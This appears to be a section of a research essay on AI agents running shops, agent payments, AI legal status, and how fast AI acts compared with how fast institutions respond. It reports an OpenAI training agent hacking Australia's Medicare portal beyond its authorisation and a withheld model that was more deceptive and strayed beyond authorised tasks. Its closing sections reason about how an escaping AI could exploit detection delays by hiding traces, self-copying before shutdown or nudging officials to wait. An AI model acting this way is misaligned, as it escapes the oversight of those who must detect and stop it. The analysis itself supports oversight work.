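In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease. It gave $100,000 and a company card to Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit.

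The worker whom Luna fired had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

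By mid-September, about $60,000 of the money was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Spending $40,000 in five months is not unusual for a new shop, which has to buy fittings and stock before it sells anything. The spending is less telling than one worker's remark to IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended.

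Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona applied for permits, advertised for a barista and interviewed candidates by phone. Lichtenberg reports that it passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. The news tracker Distill Intelligence puts sales at 44,000 kronor, roughly $5,000, and adds that Mona lost money on an event it held for publicity. Sales on this scale do not show that the café covered its rent and wages, although PYMNTS headlined its report *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

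Publicity makes all of this evidence harder to interpret. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, doubts that the San Francisco shop has any clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. Some customers come because an AI runs the shop, so it sells more than an ordinary shop with the same stock would. In September Andon Labs began offering its software, Pion, to other businesses through a waiting list. If those businesses publish their accounts, the accounts should be better evidence than results from shops that attract reporters.

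### How agents pay and hire

Agents can already use most of the payment and hiring methods that people use. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, lists a bank account, purchasing tools, email, a phone system and hiring tools among the things Luna controls. Andon Labs set these up and can take them away.

Payment companies have built services for agents. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a system that gives an agent a substitute card number linked to a customer's real card, with limits on what the agent can spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the customer authorised, which shops can check. In all three, the agent spends an identified customer's money, and the customer can withdraw permission.

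Company announcements tend to list partners instead of purchases, so they are poor evidence of use. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe began letting people buy things inside ChatGPT in September 2025, but in March 2026 OpenAI scaled the feature back and left checkout largely to the merchants.

Software can hold and spend cryptocurrency without a bank account, because a wallet needs only a secret key, which software can generate. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase launched x402, a system that lets programs pay each other over the web. When an agent requests data from a website, the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and repeats its request. The site checks the payment and sends the data.

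Coinbase announced in December 2025 that x402 had handled more than 100 million payments. Most of the payments were tiny, and many of the October payments came from people speculating on new coins. Artemis, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency data, judged much of the activity to be artificial. It put the total at about $28,000 a day in March 2026, or roughly $10 million a year, which is less than a large supermarket might take.

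Agents can hire people through ordinary job advertisements, as Luna and Mona did. They can also use RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, to find people and pay them for physical tasks. The site soon advertised hundreds of thousands of willing workers, but that figure doesn't measure how much work agents offered. A WIRED reporter who signed up that month earned nothing in two days and found that many of the tasks were publicity for AI companies. The two permanent jobs at Andon Market are better evidence that an agent can recruit someone, although a human-run company guaranteed the wages.

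### Legal capacity

In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said it owned and operated Andon Market. Luna operates much of the shop but cannot own it, because no US state or EU country treats an AI system as a legal person. An AI therefore cannot hold property, have a bank account or be a party to a contract in its own right.

An AI agent's actions can still bind someone else to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract between the people or companies that use them, even if no person looks at the terms. If Luna ordered 500 candles instead of 50, Andon Labs would probably have to pay for them. Contract law in the EU is mostly national, but courts there also attribute what software does to the person or company using it.

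Banks in both places must identify their customers, and for a company account they generally must also identify the people who own or control the company. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids this step but does not make the AI the legal owner of the money in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey. The chatbot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency whose total value briefly passed $1 billion, and the holdings in the chatbot's wallet were worth millions of dollars on paper. Ayrey controlled the wallet and later set up a foundation to look after the assets.

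In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots. The European Commission did not propose such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights would therefore be a large change in both the United States and Europe.

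Unlike an AI, a company is a legal person, so it can own a shop, employ staff and hold an account while its owners let an AI make the decisions. Andon Market works this way. The owners remain responsible for the company and can replace the agent.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that US law might allow a company with no human owners. Someone would form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires it to follow a certain program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Critics reply that many state laws dissolve such a company if it has no members for 90 days. Bayern answers that the agreement could override that rule, or that two companies could own each other. The idea remains largely untested in court, and other kinds of company are less flexible. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, and so must the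 managing directors of a GmbH, the usual form of private company in Germany.

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Laws against personhood ensure that there is someone to sue, because an AI can't be the owner, but they don't stop a company from letting an AI run its business.

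### Earning money for its own ends

In all of Andon Labs' trials, people chose the goal and kept the profits. In its account of the first phase, Anthropic warns that more intelligent and autonomous systems "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight", but Claudius did not try to save money for a purpose of its own. The trials can therefore show only whether an agent with such a purpose could make money.

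In the simulation, GPT-6 Sol's gain for the year would pay for more than 130 additional runs. But extra copies would need more vending machines, sites and customers. When GPT-6 Sol had two rivals at the same location, its average balance fell from $14,428 to $10,530. A thousand copies selling soft drinks on one street would soon have very little profit to share, so the size of the market would limit their growth even though software is easy to copy.

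Remote work is a much larger market, and Barnett imagines a paperclip-loving AI earning its living this way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An AI can still earn money by doing parts of a job cheaply, and companies already pay for a great deal of such work. But they pay the AI's developer, so the AI would need someone to act for it before it could keep any of the income.

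Better agents may overcome many of these limits. Petersson estimated in June that AI could already run a vending business, and could run a company like Walmart in two years and health care in five. These figures are a guess by someone selling the technology. Even if they proved correct, they would show only that AI systems could work within human economies, not that they must. The East India Company also worked within local institutions before its army was strong enough to take territory by force.

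An agent's failure is equally limited evidence. Luna failed to run a gift shop profitably in its first five months, but that doesn't show that a more capable system would have to stay within human markets. Luna had no way to replace its landlord, its staff or the company that paid for its computing, so its reliance on them is weak evidence of what an agent that could replace them would do.

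## Records of how fast AI acts and institutions respond

Andon Labs can cancel Luna's company card at any time, but it will do so only if it notices that something is wrong. Most of the powers people have over AI systems likewise constrain a fast system only if people notice what it has done, decide on a response and carry it out in time. Records with dates show how quickly AI systems act and how quickly institutions respond. They mostly concern programming, hacking and finance, since no known AI system has made a serious attempt to escape human control permanently.

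### A rewrite in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running programs written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig and in 2026 had AI agents translate it into another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the work among 64 copies of Claude after the first attempt went too slowly. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and each change had to pass two critical reviews. Claude then spent about 12 more hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors that prevented the new program from compiling. *The Rustification of Bun* puts the whole job at 11 days and about $165,000, and quotes Sumner's estimate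 that a small team would have needed a year. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

Doing a year's work in 11 days is about 33 times normal speed, but the year is an estimate, and much of the gain came from running many copies of the AI at once. Translating a program also suits AI unusually well, because the old version shows exactly what the new one should do and a computer can quickly check the result. The port is therefore good evidence of how fast agents can do work that computers can check, but much weaker evidence of how fast they could win over a government or build a factory.

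### Cyberattacks since September

An agent trying to break into a computer also finds out quickly whether it has succeeded. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an agent to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

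On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, a phrase that doesn't specify the size of the increase. In the spring, the number of nationally significant incidents had been fairly steady since the previous autumn, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), but that count covers only the most serious attacks. The Australian government's cyber agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 per cent more than before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The number of warnings can rise because there are more attacks or because the agency is looking harder.

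The NCSC may have needed about two months to recognise the rise in AI-assisted attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later, the agency said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. Both statements could be true, since attacks could have increased more slowly than discoveries.

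The NCSC's account is also reassuring in some ways. It said the attackers were using known weaknesses, that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that fast attacks leave many traces for defenders to follow. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agents' tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. AI helps defenders too. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

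But a fix protects only those who install it. The NCSC urged organisations on 1 December to install fixes within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Many organisations would find that hard, because they have to check that a fix won't break anything else. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. A hospital can't let an agent experiment on machines its patients depend on, whereas an attacker whose agent fails can start again.

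### Ninety-six days in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during internal training. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept access to the server.

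| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
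| 23 September | The prime minister told the public | 96 |
| 10 November | The government announced plans for an AI regulator | 144 |

OpenAI took 54 of the first 96 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident in July had led it to review billions of earlier runs. It then wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive in September. Marles says the chief executive did not mention the breach.

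The government was responsible for the last 13 days, because Services Australia waited until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but they were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the breach was anything new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early.

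The low stakes may explain some of the delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs in October after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. So Australia can respond in less than 96 days. But officials did not know about the Medicare breach for the first 83 days, so they could not have treated it as urgent until then.

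### Ninety days at 50 times human speed

Suppose an AI system works at 50 times human speed and people take 90 days to respond to something it has done. In that time it can do as much work as a person would in 4,500 days, or about 12 years. The factor of 50 is an assumption, somewhat higher than the 33 in Sumner's port.

This holds only if the system never has to wait, for instance for a delivery or for cells to grow in a laboratory. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the time a human team would need, each year of human work takes the system 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 years. Ninety days then gives it only about two years of work:

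| Part of the work that takes as long as it would for people | Work completed in 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 12 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 6 months |

How much a system could do during a 90-day delay therefore depends heavily on the task. It could search a great deal of software for flaws and copy itself onto other computers, because neither involves much waiting. It could not build a robot factory, which takes 6 to 9 months even in China, however quickly it drew up the plans. It could run many experiments at once, but it could not finish one that takes 100 days.

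### How long laws take

New laws take much longer than 90 days. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans applied six months later. The rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

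The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were also due to apply in August 2026. Technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were running late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in that time a system working at 50 times human speed could do work that would take a person 75 years.

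That figure overstates the problem, because people don't need a new law each time an AI system misbehaves. Laws against hacking and fraud already exist, and a company can switch off its own agent without asking anyone. The dates matter because they determine which powers officials have when something goes wrong. Evaluators inside OpenAI, for example, might have learned of the Medicare breach well before September. Existing law may also fit AI agents badly. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. His government wants to update the criminal law and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

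### Rules that existed before the emergency

Institutions can respond within seconds if people have agreed in advance on what to do. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell within minutes to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Selling slowed, buyers returned, and the contract's price began to recover. The pause worked nearly five months before regulators published their explanation of the crash.

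Individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly traded for a cent. Five weeks later regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Separate rules, known as circuit breakers, stop trading across the whole US stock market, and did so for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020. Automatic pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of them made it hard for investors to tell what many funds were worth.

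Circuit breakers can be this fast because they depend on a single number, require no discussion and are used by an exchange that can stop its own trading. A bank could similarly freeze an agent's account after an unusually large payment. But an agent that knew the limit could keep each payment just below it, and nobody has an equally simple measure of whether an AI system is deceiving people.

The American response to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 required human judgement. On Thursday 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on Friday. By Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had agreed to protect all the bank's depositors, who could use their money again on Monday. Officials used an emergency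 power that Congress had created in 1991.

Officials had two days to decide what to do because most banking stops at the weekend, but an AI system need not stop then. They also already knew a lot about the bank, which had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed. Supervisors had had much longer than a weekend to make it fix those problems, but had not done so in time.

AI companies can also set rules for themselves. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI already had the tests, the standards and control of the model, so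 it could stop the release without a new law or a court order. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

This case shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss on safety grounds. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't stop it from acting inside the company. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products.

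### Slow adoption

Companies also take time to adopt AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article from December 2026, cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. This figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI diffuses slowly.

The figure doesn't measure how much those businesses rely on AI. A shop that uses a chatbot to write the occasional advertisement counts the same as a bank that lets agents handle payments, so the figure probably overstates how much of the economy AI systems could influence today. But the firms that matter most to an AI system may use AI much more than average. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use it, and Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate especially quickly. A system trying to protect its supply of computing power could learn a lot from working for a few dozen of those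 firms, even if most restaurants and builders never used AI.

Slow adoption can also make attacks easier. An organisation that takes years to adopt AI may also take months to replace old software, which unauthorised AI agents can exploit.

### Which delays an AI system could exploit

The delay before detection is the easiest for a fast system to exploit, because nobody is trying to stop it yet. The system can lengthen this delay by hiding its traces or keeping its actions small. The Medicare agent seems to have done neither, yet OpenAI still took 54 days to find the breach.

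If officials have agreed on a response beforehand, an AI system has less opportunity to act while they decide, but it has more if the event is unfamiliar or they disagree. A system that advises the officials could also encourage them to wait for more evidence, which would probably be easier than persuading them to approve something dangerous.

How easily an AI system can be stopped depends on where it is running. A company can stop an agent in its own data centre within minutes. If the agent has copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers, someone has to find each copy and persuade or compel the owner to remove it. The response can also come too late to undo all the harm, as when officials froze only about half of the money from the Binance theft.

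Speeding up one step of the response may not be enough. Suppose a system needed ten days to make enough copies of itself outside the company to survive a shutdown, and people responded as slowly as they did in Australia. If the government cut its 13 days to one, the response would still take 84 days. If OpenAI found and reported the breach within a day but the government still took 13, the response would take 14 days. Doing both would cut it to two days, in time to stop the system. In practice, OpenAI would probably switch off its own agent without waiting for the government, so early detection by the company matters most.

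### Incidents that nobody has found

The record includes only incidents that somebody discovered. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the Medicare breach the "first known instance" of an AI agent hacking a government website. The breach could have stayed unknown if other agents had not hacked Hugging Face a few weeks later. The Australian review mentions comparable incidents outside Australia, which OpenAI and Anthropic revealed afterwards.

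Ten known incidents would mean 20 in total if people discover half of all incidents, and 100 if they discover a tenth. The discovered incidents are also likely to be clumsier than the undiscovered ones.

Known incidents also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose half of all breaches are discovered after 60 days and the other half after three years. Someone who studied only breaches that happened in the past year would find an average delay of 60 days, because none of the slower cases would have been discovered yet. The 54 days that OpenAI needed may also be shorter than usual.

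The records can also make institutions look slower than they are. Reporters write about a breach that took months to come out, but rarely about an agent that a company stopped within seconds or a flaw fixed before anyone exploited it. Companies could partly correct both biases by planting harmless test breaches among their agents' ordinary work and recording how many their monitors catch, and how soon. But these tests would measure only how well the monitors catch the kinds of breach the testers thought of.
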